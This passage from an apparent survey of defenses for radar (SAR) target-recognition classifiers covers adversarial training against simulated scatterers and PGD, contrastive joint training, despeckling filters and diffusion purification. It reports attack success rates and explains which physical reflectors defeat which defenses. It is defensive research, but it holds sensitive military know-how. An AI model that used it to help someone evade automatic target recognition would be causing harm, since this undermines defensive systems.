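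*BLTOO-MFFL* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for the network architecture, whereas the methods so far train an architecture chosen by a person to be robust. Across a population of candidate designs, the algorithm varies the network's building blocks, the learning rate, and the weights of several loss terms taken at different depths. It trains each candidate and scores it on clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and number of parameters. It keeps the candidates that no other beats on all three measures, so the user can choose among several trade-offs.

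Zhang and colleagues report better results than five other search-based methods on FUSAR-Ship and OpenSARShip under several types of attack. Their search uses robustness as a criterion for choosing a network, which differs from training the network on adversarial examples, though the two can be combined. Such a search favors any design on which the scoring attack fails, including one that merely gives the attack poor gradients, a weakness that ordinary adversarial training shares only in part. The final network therefore needs to be tested with stronger attacks than those that guided the search.

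## Adversarial training with simulated radar scatterers

PGD training prepares a network for small changes to every pixel, but not for reflectors that a crew adds to its vehicle. A defender can train against such reflectors by replacing PGD in the training loop with a search for harmful scatterers, as Peng and colleagues did for A-ConvNet. Wang and colleagues later trained a network on both kinds of attack together.

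### The search over reflector parameters

The outer minimization over the weights θ stays as before, and only the inner maximization changes:

min_θ E [ max_S L(x + R(S), y; θ) ], with S = (s₁, …, s_N)

Each s holds the seven ASCM parameters of one scatterer, and R(S) is the image that the N scatterers would produce on their own. The budget limits the number of scatterers and the range of each parameter. In Peng and colleagues' settings, a scatterer may lie anywhere in the 88×88 crop and be up to five pixels long.

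To compute R(S), the program evaluates the ASCM on a grid of 85 frequencies and 85 aspect angles, pads the grid with zeros to 128×128 and applies an inverse Fourier transform. It adds the amplitude of the result to the training image and clips the sum to between 0 and 1. The imaging steps are differentiable, so the program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a scatterer's position, length or strength.

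Three scatterers have only 21 parameters to optimize, compared with 7,744 pixels, but the result depends more on where the search starts. PGD reaches nearly the same loss from almost any starting point. The gradient for a scatterer's position describes only the immediate neighborhood, and a much better position may lie on the other side of the vehicle. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of the starting position using one scatterer and a shortened search. The average fooling rate over eight networks was 45.6% when the search started on the vehicle or in its shadow, 34.0% when it started anywhere in the image, and 20.9% when it started in the background.

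Their full search therefore starts on the vehicle or in the shadow. It picks a type of scatterer at random, such as a dihedral or a sphere, and fixes the parameters that define that type. At each iteration, it moves the other parameters in the direction that raises the loss, as PGD does, but with a random step size that adapts to the steps that worked. It keeps every move that raises the loss and about half of those that do not, which helps it leave a poor position. One run works on 100 candidate sets for up to 90 iterations and can stop early once a candidate pushes the network's confidence in the true class below 10%.

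A full run can thus test 9,000 altered versions of a single image, too many to repeat for every image in every pass through the training data. Peng and colleagues therefore limit the training search to one candidate set of three scatterers and 20 iterations. This cuts the computation by a factor of 450, to about twice that of ten-step PGD. The network then trains on the images with these scatterers added.

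### Results on A-ConvNet

Peng and colleagues compared an ordinary A-ConvNet with one trained against scatterer attacks and one trained against PGD attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent. The scatterer attacks in the test used the full search, so they were considerably stronger than those in training.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Scatterer training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
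| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Scatterer training raises accuracy under scatterer attacks by 38 to 45 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one point. It also helps against one or two scatterers, although training always used three. Three scatterers still fool the trained network more than half the time.

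These appear to be white-box results against each defended network. Three scatterers fooled the PGD-trained network on 89% of the images. Transferred examples probably would not have reached that rate, since three scatterers computed for one network fooled another only 25.7% of the time on average.

Each kind of training protects only against the attack it uses. PGD training barely changes accuracy under scatterers, and scatterer training lowers accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%. Neither defense helps much if an attacker can choose between PGD and three scatterers for each image. Accuracy is then at most 8.1% for the ordinary network, 10.9% after PGD training and 13.4% after scatterer training.

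Adversarial training also lowered the network's average confidence in the wrong class from 91.0% to 80.7% on images where three scatterers caused a misclassification. That confidence is still high enough to mislead an operator who relies on it.

Protection against real reflectors depends on how well the simulated limits match them. The search caps a scatterer's brightness at that of the target's strongest point. SAR processing usually rescales an image so that its brightest pixel is 1, so a reflector above this cap would darken everything else. When Peng and colleagues raised the cap by half a decibel (about 6% in amplitude), the fooling rate of one scatterer against an ordinary A-ConvNet rose from 48% to 75%. They did not report how the scatterer-trained network performs under the higher cap. This is an obvious weakness, because a crew could use a larger reflector.

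In another respect, the simulated attacker is probably too strong. Elongated scatterers, such as dihedrals, had an average fooling rate of 57.5%, about 35 points higher than point-like ones. A crew might choose trihedrals because they need no careful aiming, but trihedrals are point-like and so less effective. The search also fits its scatterers to each image, whereas the four trihedrals of Lemeire and colleagues have to work from viewing directions that the attacker does not know in advance. A network that resists the simulated attack may well resist the trihedrals too, but Peng and colleagues tested their defense only against their own attack and PGD.

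### Why the protection does not carry over

The size of the scatterers' effect is part of the explanation. On average, 99% of the energy of three scatterers falls on 96 of the 7,744 pixels, and each of those pixels changes by roughly 90 gray levels, compared with at most 4 under PGD. Their total change has a Euclidean length of 3.58, while the longest change PGD can make has a length of 1.38. The scatterer attack therefore lies far outside the region that PGD training covers. This explains why PGD training fails against scatterers, but not why scatterer training makes a network more vulnerable to PGD.

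In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) offer a possible reason. They study a task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class. There are also d weak features, where d is large. Each has a mean of only +η or −η, depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The weak features behave like the faint pixels in the earlier linear example. Their sum classifies well until an attacker shifts all of them slightly. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum averages 200 for the positive class, and lowering every feature by 0.04 moves that average to −200. The same change does not affect the predictions of a classifier that uses only the strong feature. If the attacker can instead change only one feature, but by 2, they can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 and defeat that classifier, while the same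 change to a weak feature only lowers the average sum from 200 to 198.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier on this task has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. On such a task, robustness to one attack requires features that the other attack can easily change.

PGD resembles the small change in every feature, and a reflector resembles the large change in one. PGD training would then make a network rely more on strong echoes, which fits the relevance maps from Chen, Zhang and colleagues. Scatterer training would make it rely less on single bright points and more on faint evidence spread across the image, which PGD can easily manipulate. This is a hypothesis for radar, because Tramèr and Boneh ran their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs. It also fits only half of the results.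 If the conflict worked in both directions, PGD training should have made A-ConvNet more vulnerable to scatterers, but its accuracy under one scatterer hardly changed (39.6% and 39.3%).

Some of the trained network's robustness may also come from relying on the background. The training search starts its scatterers on the vehicle or in the shadow, so the surrounding ground stays mostly clean, and the network can reduce its loss by relying more on it. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) uses "negative robustness" for apparent robustness that comes from relying on the background instead of the target's scattering. Shaya's result with the vehicles removed shows that MSTAR backgrounds contain enough information for this. Testing the scatterer-trained network on images without vehicles would show whether it happened here. Peng and colleagues showed, for a few images, that the trained network's attention maps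 change little when scatterers appear, but the same could be true of a network that relied mainly on the ground.

A third possibility is that the ordinary network was less robust to PGD than its 41.9% suggests. The A-ConvNet that Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained normally fell to 26.3% at a quarter of the budget. Differences in image format and training could explain this gap, but so could gradient masking in Peng and colleagues' ordinary network. In that case, scatterer training might have removed the masking and exposed an existing weakness. Testing the ordinary network with a stronger attack, or one that does not use gradients, would help settle the question.

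### FACTUAL: both threats in one training set

Wang and colleagues trained on both threats in *FACTUAL*, which is a natural step if training on one does not protect against the other.

The scatterers come from the on-target attack of Ye and colleagues. The attack maximizes the classification loss plus a positioning score that is constant on the vehicle and drops off quickly outside it. While a scatterer is on the vehicle, the score has no gradient, so only the classification loss guides the search. If the scatterer drifts off the edge, the score's gradient moves it back.

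For each training image, the program makes two randomly altered copies, for example with a different crop or contrast. It adds a PGD perturbation with a budget of 8/255 to one copy and three on-target scatterers to the other. The original image stays in the set, because training on attacked images alone would lower clean accuracy. This turns 27,000 crops of MSTAR images into 81,000 training images.

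An encoder, here ResNet50, turns each image i into a list of numbers fᵢ. Pretraining minimizes the supervised contrastive loss:

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} log [ exp(fᵢ·f_p/τ) / Σ_{a ∈ A(i)} exp(fᵢ·f_a/τ) ]

P(i) contains the other images of i's class, whether clean or attacked, and A(i) contains all images except i. The product fᵢ·f_p measures how similar two representations are. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how much differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the share of the total similarity that comes from one image of i's class, and the loss is small when images of that class account for nearly all of the total.

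Suppose an attacked T-72 is compared with one other T-72 and one T-62, with τ set to 0.1. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, respectively, the other T-72 has 98% of the total and the loss is 0.02. If the attack has reversed the two similarities, that share is 2% and the loss is 4.0. Training then changes the encoder so that the attacked image moves back toward the T-72s. Because the scatterer and PGD versions of all T-72 images belong to the same group, the encoder has to learn features that both attacks leave intact, if such features exist.

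After pretraining, the method adds a linear classifier that computes one weighted sum of the encoder's representation for each class. It then trains the encoder and classifier together on clean and attacked images, using the standard cross-entropy loss.

FACTUAL reached 94.4% accuracy on a mixture of PGD and scatterer attacks, compared with 44.5% for a ResNet50 trained only on clean images. On clean images, the two models reached 99.7% and 99.6%, respectively. FACTUAL's accuracy under PGD alone, reported earlier, was 89.6%. If the mixture contained equal numbers of both attacks and used the same PGD tests as that earlier result, FACTUAL's accuracy under scatterers alone would be about 99%, more than twice the 46.3% that Peng and colleagues achieved against three scatterers.

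Such a large improvement calls for some suspicion, because the undefended network's score of 44.5% suggests that the attacks in the FACTUAL test were rather weak. PGD at 8/255 left the undefended ResNet18 of Xu and colleagues with 2.0% accuracy. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured 30.5% for an undefended classifier under three on-target scatterers. The average of the two is about 16%. The scatterer search in the FACTUAL test ran for only ten iterations, and Wang and colleagues do not name the network on which they computed the test attacks. If it was not the defended one, the 94.4% measures resistance to transfer attacks.

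The paper's averages over clean and attacked images also seem inconsistent, though this is a smaller concern. FACTUAL's average of 96.1% fits a test set with equal numbers of clean, PGD and scatterer images. On the same set, the ordinary network should average 62.9%, but the paper lists 73.4%.

Wang and colleagues also did not train a version on PGD alone or on scatterers alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the mixture and how much from the contrastive loss. They expect the mixture to help against unfamiliar attacks too, but they tested only the two kinds of attack in the training set. FACTUAL is good evidence that a network can learn to classify both kinds of altered image without losing clean accuracy. It is still unknown whether it can do so against an attacker who targets the trained network.

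### Several threats at once

Tramèr and Boneh describe two ways to train on several threats, and both apply directly to radar. Both start by computing a PGD example and a scatterer example for each image. The "max" strategy trains only on the example with the higher loss, which matches an attacker who picks the better method each time. The "avg" strategy trains on both and averages the losses. FACTUAL's fine-tuning is closer to "avg". With ten PGD steps and 20 scatterer iterations, either strategy would take about three times as long as PGD training alone.

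On digits and small photographs, networks trained with the "max" strategy usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained against each attack separately. The worst case was a digit classifier trained on three kinds of norm-bounded attack, whose accuracy fell to 52% under gradient-free attacks. It had seemed to resist all three kinds because training had masked its gradients for two of the norms. A jointly trained radar classifier would also need to be tested with gradient-free attacks.

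Newer work on photographs shows that the problem is still hard. The usual measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialized networks and chooses among them for each input. Under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks (the L1 norm is the sum of all absolute pixel changes), it reached a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for the two earlier methods tested. On 100 classes of larger photographs, it reached 39.7%, with a clean accuracy of 73.6%. MSTAR has only ten classes and is a much easier task, so these figures do not predict what radar classifiers could achieve.

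The other difficulty is computation, because each added threat requires its own search. One remedy is to pick a single attack at random for each training step. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes a refinement that more often picks the attacks the network is currently weakest against, but notes that this also becomes computationally demanding when there are many attacks. The computation should be manageable for a radar classifier that has to cover only PGD and scatterers.

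FACTUAL seems to have no direct successor in radar. The 2026 study by Wickramasinghe and colleagues shares two authors with FACTUAL but trains on PGD alone and defines robustness as accuracy under PGD. Peng and colleagues' PGD-trained A-ConvNet would count as robust by that definition, even though three scatterers fool it nine times out of ten.

In 2026, Brignac and colleagues tested a defense against both threats that does not use adversarial training. A generative model redraws the suspect image from several other viewing angles, and a majority vote over the classifier's predictions decides the label. With ten views, accuracy on 500 MSTAR images was 94.2% under PGD with a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and 85.6% under three on-target scatterers. The undefended classifier scored 0% and 30.5%. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed as the budget grew, which suggests that the attack did not take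 the generative model into account.

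## Despeckling and smoothing filters

Radar engineers have long used filters to remove speckle. Many adversarial perturbations also look like fine grain, so the same filters may remove them before the image reaches the classifier. These filters need no adversarial examples and little computing time, but they help only if the perturbation is fine-grained.

### Turning speckle into additive noise

Most denoising methods assume that noise adds to the signal and is equally strong everywhere. Speckle multiplies the signal (y = x · n), so despeckling methods often start by taking the logarithm:

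log y = log x + log n

For a single look, log n has a standard deviation of 1.28 at any brightness x. Its mean is −0.58, so a filter that averages logarithms and converts back gives only 56% of the true intensity unless it adds a correction.

After this step, a denoiser made for photographs can work on radar images. *SAR Image Despeckling by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares this approach with training a network on SAR images from the start. In *SAR image despeckling through convolutional neural networks*, Chierchia (2017) trained a network to estimate the speckle itself, which the program then subtracts from the image.

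An adversarial perturbation of a given size changes the logarithm of a dark pixel more than that of a bright one. Adding four gray levels to a shadow pixel with an amplitude of 4 raises its logarithm by 0.69, but adding them to a pixel with an amplitude of 200 raises its logarithm by only 0.02. Speckle gives the logarithm of the amplitude a standard deviation of 0.64, half that of the logarithm of the intensity. On the ground and in the shadow, the perturbation is thus mostly no larger than the speckle. A filter strong enough to remove the speckle should also remove the perturbation, provided that the perturbation varies from pixel to pixel as speckle does.

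### One altered pixel under three filters

Nine neighboring ground pixels might have the values 8, 21 and 14 in the top row; 17, 12 and 25 in the middle row; and 10, 6 and 16 in the bottom row. An attacker raises the center pixel from 12 to 200.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. It is also a common defense for camera images, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) credits it with suppressing adversarial noise while preserving edges. Suppose an attack raises one pixel in a nine-pixel neighborhood to 200, so that the sorted values are 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 17, 21, 25 and 200. The filter sets the center pixel to 16, compared with 14 without the attack. The altered pixel has little effect because the median does not depend on how extreme the largest value is.

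A Gaussian filter computes a weighted average in which the nearest pixels count most. With a 3×3 window and a standard deviation of one pixel, the center pixel has a weight of 0.20, and its filtered value is 53 instead of 15. The neighbors also rise, by 14 to 23 levels. The filter spreads the sharp point into a low, wide bump, which may still affect the classifier.

Lee-type filters, which are specific to radar, estimate the local reflectivity from the mean m of the window and the pixel's own value y:

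x̂ = m + k (y − m), with k = 1 − Cₙ²/C_y²

C_y is the standard deviation in the window divided by the mean, and Cₙ is the same ratio for pure speckle, about 0.52 for single-look amplitudes. If the values in the window vary no more than speckle would, the filter sets k to 0 and returns the mean. If they vary much more, k approaches 1 and the pixel barely changes. In the altered patch, k is 0.90 and the filter returns 184.

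The filter's designers intended this, since a very bright pixel in a real image usually belongs to a target. The improved Lee sigma filter goes further and leaves clusters of very bright pixels untouched. Such filters are poorly suited to defense because they smooth the open ground thoroughly but let small perturbations and added reflections through on the vehicle, where neighboring pixels differ a lot.

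Even the median filter has trouble removing a reflection several pixels wide. With a 3×3 window, a pixel stays bright only if at least five of the nine pixels in the window are bright. If a reflector produces a 3×3 block of bright pixels, the window contains nine bright pixels at the block's center, six at the middle of each side, and four at each corner. The filter therefore removes only the corners and leaves a cross of five pixels at full brightness. A 5×5 block also loses only its four corners. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, 99% of the energy of a single adversarial scatterer was spread over 50 pixels on average, far more than the nine in the window.

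### The filter experiment over eight networks

Peng and colleagues tested how well attacks work after filtering, using the same eight networks and 1,000 MSTAR images as in their main attack tests. They computed each attack without accounting for the filter, then filtered the attacked images. The filter window was 3×3 pixels for A-ConvNet, which takes 88×88 images, and 7×7 for the other seven networks, which take 224×224 images. The last column of the table shows the results of shrinking the larger images to 88×88 and enlarging them again, without a filter. All figures are average fooling rates in percent.

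| Attack | No filter | Median | Gaussian | Shrink and enlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 12.7 |
| DeepFool | 96.1 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| PGD | 53.8 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| Sparse PGD | 80.4 | 0.2 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| JSMA (A-ConvNet only) | 71.7 | 11.9 | 48.9 | 71.7 |
| One scatterer | 53.7 | 40.1 | 43.0 | 53.7 |
| Three scatterers | 87.2 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Speckle-variant attack | 85.6 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

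Sparse PGD and JSMA change a limited number of pixels by a large amount. As in the worked example, the median filter removes most of these changes, while the Gaussian filter only spreads them out.

The strong result against C&W (Carlini–Wagner) is due more to the attack than to the filter. C&W minimizes the change needed to cause a misclassification, so its images lie barely on the wrong side of a class boundary, and almost any disturbance sends them back. Adding weak random noise reduced its fooling rate to 19.3%. The attack has a setting that pushes images further past the boundary, but Peng and colleagues left it at zero.

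Median filtering makes scatterers less effective, but they still cause many errors. The filter trims the edges of a reflection and lowers narrow peaks, and Peng and colleagues found that a scatterer needs a certain strength to work. Filtering raised the eight networks' average accuracy on images with three scatterers from 12.8% to 37.3%. Scatterer training brought A-ConvNet to 46.3% accuracy in a harder, apparently white-box test.

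The speckle-variant attack, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, loses the least effectiveness under filtering. At each step it blurs the gradient with a 15×15 Gaussian window before using it, so the perturbation is already smooth and a smaller filter removes little of it. The attacker only needs to expect some smoothing and does not need to know which filter the defender uses.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026), a study outside radar, offers a geometric explanation for such results. An ideal filter leaves natural images unchanged and moves all other images toward them, so it cancels perturbations that lead far from natural images but cannot fully suppress those that stay close. By this account, a filter can remove a pattern of single-pixel changes because it is unlike anything a radar produces.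 It cannot remove a simulated reflection without also damaging the target, because the reflection follows the same scattering model as the vehicle's real echoes.

The texture of the altered area matters more than its size. LAVAN, an attack designed for photographs, fills a patch about 14% as wide as the image, much larger than the filter window. The median filter still reduced its fooling rate from 38.9% to 2.2%, presumably because the values inside the patch vary from one pixel to the next.

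### Why the figures for pixel attacks flatter the filters

Seven of the eight networks take enlarged images as input. An attack on a 224×224 input can alter details two and a half times finer than the pixels of the 88×88 crop, and no real radar echo contains such details. Shrinking the image removes them, and this alone reduced PGD's fooling rate from 53.8% to 8.5%, about as much as the median filter did. Much of the apparent benefit of filtering against PGD therefore probably comes from removing details that only the enlargement made possible.

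A-ConvNet avoids this problem, but the averages are little help in judging how well filters protect it, because PGD fooled it on only 5.3% of the images even without a filter. Peng and colleagues ran one attack, JSMA, on A-ConvNet alone, and the median filter reduced its success rate to 11.9%. This is decent evidence that the filter works against sparse changes at the radar's own pixel size, but it does not cover attacks that change every pixel.

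The perturbation budget was also small. Peng and colleagues limited PGD to about 1.4/255, the average change per pixel that three scatterers cause, to make the attacks comparable. When a perturbation is larger, more of it remains after filtering. *SRAW-Attack* tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail much as a smoothing filter does, on a ResNet trained on MSTAR. Its PGD images differed from the originals by about 7 gray levels (root mean square, calculated from the reported image quality). Compression reduced the fooling rate from 79.1% to 46.2%.

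The attack in *SRAW-Attack* moves nine control points and warps the image smoothly between them, without adding anything to it. The shifts can be larger in the background than on the vehicle. JPEG compression only reduced the fooling rate from 81.7% to 78.6%, and smoothing cannot move the displaced parts of the image back. Producing such a warp with a real radar would be difficult, according to the study, so the threat comes mainly from someone who can edit the image file.

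In Peng and colleagues' test, the attacker also did not know about the filter. An attacker who knows about it can include it when computing the gradient, and the fooling rates in the table do not show how often that attack would succeed.

### The cost to clean accuracy

A filter that removes an attacker's bright pixels can also remove small parts of the vehicle. A 3×3 median filter erases a line one pixel wide because the line covers only three of the nine pixels in any window. A gun barrel or hatch edge can produce such a line. On MSTAR, the window spans about half a meter, and similar vehicles such as the BTR-60 and BTR-70 may differ mainly in details of this size.

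The loss of accuracy may be small on easy images. Peng and colleagues list no result for filtered images without an attack, but their results for sparse attacks allow an estimate. After median filtering, the fooling rate of sparse PGD was 0.2%. That rate counts every wrong answer, so the filter alone is unlikely to have caused more errors than that. However, the test used only images that all eight networks had classified correctly, which left out those near a class boundary, where lost detail matters most.

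Part of any accuracy loss from filtering occurs because a network trained on grainy images receives smooth ones, which it may misclassify even where the important details survive. Retraining on filtered images removes this mismatch, since the network learns what each vehicle looks like after smoothing and stops relying on details that the filter destroys. However, retraining cannot separate two classes that differ only in structures too narrow for the filter to preserve.

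Retraining also makes tests harder to interpret, because adversarial examples computed on the original network are then only transfer attacks. The retrained network is now vulnerable to smooth patterns that pass through the filter, so a fair test would attack the filter and the network together.

### Denoisers trained with the classifier

A separate denoiser aims for a clean picture, whether or not the details it keeps are the ones that identify the vehicle. Training it together with the classifier addresses this. The classification loss then flows back through the classifier into the denoiser, which learns to preserve whatever helps to tell the classes apart. A typical objective is

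L = L_class + λ · L_denoise

where λ sets how much the quality of the picture matters compared with the correct answer.

One such system, DCC-CNNs, consists of a despeckling network followed by a classification network. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020), it classified ten types of ground target with more than 82% accuracy. That is well below the 98 to 99% usual on ordinary MSTAR images, but the test images had strong speckle at varying levels.

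*Robust SAR Automatic Target Recognition Via Adversarial Learning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2021) also starts from the objection that conventional denoising is independent of the recognition model and so limits recognition performance. "Adversarial learning" in the title refers to a training method in which two networks compete. Typically, one produces cleaned images and the other tries to distinguish them from genuinely clean ones, which forces the first to improve. The second network is used only during training. The paper addresses noise, so its results are not evidence of resistance to adversarial examples.

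*Speckle-Noise-Invariant Convolutional Neural Network for SAR Target Recognition* applies the improved Lee sigma filter to the images before training and adds a penalty for feature variations caused by speckle. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, describes a penalty of this type that reduces the difference between the features of a raw image and those of its despeckled version. This approach resembles UACL, except that UACL searches for the most harmful version of an image instead of relying on the speckle already present.

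Random noise is a much weaker test than a perturbation chosen by an attacker, so a network can become very tolerant of speckle and still be easy to fool. Training the denoiser and classifier jointly does not hide either one from a white-box attacker, who can treat them as one deeper network and compute gradients through both.

### Despeckling networks as targets

A learned despeckler can itself be attacked. *Exploring the Robustness of Deep Image Despeckling Models in an Adversarial Perspective* examines such networks under a version of PGD that tries to degrade the restored image rather than cause a wrong classification. Putting a despeckling network in front of a classifier may therefore add a second weak point. Median and Gaussian filters have no learned weights to exploit, but an attacker can still account for them when designing a perturbation.

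Recent designs try to make the despeckler more stable by building in a diffusion equation, which evens out brightness between neighboring pixels step by step. (These equations are unrelated to the generative diffusion models used for purification.) *A tunable despeckling neural network stabilized via diffusion equation* (2026) reports that its model removes the rapid pixel-to-pixel oscillations that attacks introduce. *Adversarial Attack Priors-Based Nondivergence Diffusion Equation Model for SAR Speckle Removal* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge of likely perturbations to control how strongly its model smooths the image. The model smooths strongly in uniform or badly corrupted areas and weakly near edges and fine structures.

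Both studies evaluate the restored image, and Cheng and colleagues measure how well their model suppresses noise and preserves structure. Neither measure shows whether a classifier would identify the target correctly. Weak smoothing near edges improves the image but could also preserve an added reflector, as the Lee filter does.

Gao and colleagues list one input defense with recognition tests on radar images. The tests covered MSTAR and OpenSARShip, five networks including A-ConvNet, and seven attacks on pixels. Two of the attacks, HopSkipJump and Square, use only the classifier's outputs, so hiding gradients would not stop them. None of the seven used reflectors, although reflector attacks survived filtering best among the physically plausible attacks in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

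## Purification with learned generative models

A purifier is a network trained on clean images. It replaces an attacked image with a similar one that fits its training data, and the classifier then labels the replacement. A median filter, by contrast, applies the same rule to every image, so it can erase a gun barrel along with an attacker's bright pixel. Purification works if the attack has made the image unlike anything the sensor would normally produce, and if the closest clean image still shows the right target. Many purifiers, like filters, need no adversarial examples.

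### Autoencoders and GANs

Early purifiers were autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on clean images keeps the features those images share and tends to lose adversarial patterns. A radar version, SGCIF-VAE, reached over 90% accuracy on MSTAR against weak perturbations and over 60% against stronger ones, according to *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026).

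A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, as some of the denoisers above do, but its generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. Defense-GAN (2018) searches for the list whose image is closest to the attacked one and passes that image to the classifier. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, point out that the search takes hundreds of steps per image and that GANs are hard to train. A generator may also learn only part of the data. If it cannot produce an image of a BTR-70 from behind, the search will return another view or another vehicle.

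SARGAN is a GAN built to clean up SAR signals, but Le, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Corrupting Data to Remove Deceptive Perturbation*, tested it as a defense only on handwritten digits, clothing images and small photographs. They added Gaussian noise to each attacked image and had SARGAN remove it, hoping to remove the perturbation as well. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, a PGD attack that did not account for the purifier reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 1.0%. One SARGAN raised it to 21.2%, and a chain of four raised it to 51.6%.

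### Diffusion purification step by step

Diffusion models also purify an attacked image by adding noise and removing it, but they remove it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this defense, called DiffPure. During training, the program adds Gaussian noise of a randomly chosen strength to a clean image and trains a network to estimate that noise.

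1. The program adds Gaussian noise to the image, up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1.
2. It runs the learned process in reverse, from t* back to 0. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the program removes a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. The classifier labels the result.

The first step needs only one calculation:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

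Here xₐ is the attacked image and z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel. The factor α(t) falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1, when the image is almost entirely noise. It is unrelated to the exponent α in the scattering center model.

Many diffusion models divide this interval into 1,000 steps and use the same standard schedule for α. For an 8-bit image, the noise then has a standard deviation, measured relative to the image, of about 6 gray levels after 10 steps, 22 after 50, 52 after 120 and 157 after 300. Because the noise is random, purifying the same image twice gives two slightly different results.

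### How much noise to add

The added noise buries fine detail, which the reverse process then has to redraw from what the network has learned about clean images. The perturbation disappears only to the extent that the network fails to reproduce it. The noise itself does not cancel the perturbation. In the earlier linear example, an attack with a budget of 4/255 shifted the classifier's score by 1.2, while random noise of 52 gray levels typically shifts it by only 0.18.

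With too little noise, the perturbation remains visible to the network, which treats it as part of the picture and preserves it. With too much, the target disappears too, and the network draws a plausible image of something else. Nie and colleagues support both halves of this argument with a theorem. They first prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily more alike as the noise increases. They then bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the original clean image x. With γ written out in terms of α, the bound is

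‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ √(1/α(t*) − 1) + C₂ ln(1/α(t*))

The bound holds with high probability. C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixels, and C₂ on how large the network's outputs can become. The last two terms represent the damage from excess noise. They are zero at t* = 0 and grow with t*. The perturbation's length ‖δ‖ stays in the bound at every noise level, so this second result does not show that purification helps. It also does not give a value for t*, so defenders have to find one by experiment.

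Nie and colleagues expect the best t* to be fairly small, since most perturbations are small. For face photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255, they show good results at t* = 0.3, about 300 steps in the standard schedule. They also tested the defense with attacks that computed gradients through the whole purifier. The defense's robust accuracy exceeded that of the best adversarially trained networks by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. However, *DiffAttack* (2023) describes a later attack that succeeded against such purifiers.

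Two newer methods, both designed for photographs, try to add more noise without losing the subject. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) applies strong noise only to the pixels that the classifier relies on most and weak noise to the rest. *NADD* (2026) adds strong noise everywhere and then corrects the image during the reverse process so that it stays close to the input. According to *NADD*, existing diffusion purifiers are too slow to be practical, and their low noise levels limit their robustness.

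### UAD-RS on aerial and satellite photographs

Yu and colleagues applied diffusion purification to remote sensing in a system called UAD-RS. They used four data sets, none of them SAR. UCM contains 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 land-use classes, and AID contains 10,000 in 30 classes. The other two, Vaihingen and Zurich Summer, are for segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They trained one diffusion model on each data set and used it against all seven attacks.

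To choose the noise level, the program purifies 100 attacked images at each of 12 settings, from 10 to 120 steps out of 1,000. It runs the purified images through the classifier's feature layers and compares the mean and spread of their features with those of clean training images, using the Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how realistic generated images are. The program then uses the setting with the closest match for all images from that attack.

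This procedure works without labels or details of the attack, but it needs a batch of images attacked in the same way. A radar operator who sees one suspect vehicle has no such batch and would have to set the noise level in advance.

The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet18, which scored 96.4% on clean images from both data sets. PSGAN is an earlier GAN purifier that also uses adversarial training. IFGSM is FGSM repeated in small steps, while Jitter and TPGD are gradient attacks that use other loss functions. Mixcut and Mixup are transfer attacks computed on a substitute network.

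| Attack | UCM, no defense → UAD-RS | AID, no defense → UAD-RS | AID, PSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.9 → 78.0 | 15.3 → 66.5 | 80.5 |
| IFGSM | 0.0 → 66.5 | 0.0 → 56.4 | 61.3 |
| C&W | 0.0 → 66.9 | 0.0 → 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Jitter | 6.3 → 80.5 | 3.7 → 69.3 | 81.8 |
| TPGD | 35.8 → 75.5 | 34.5 → 62.2 | 72.6 |
| Mixcut | 8.3 → 54.2 | 2.6 → 34.8 | 33.2 |
| Mixup | 3.6 → 49.0 | 0.1 → 34.5 | 29.6 |

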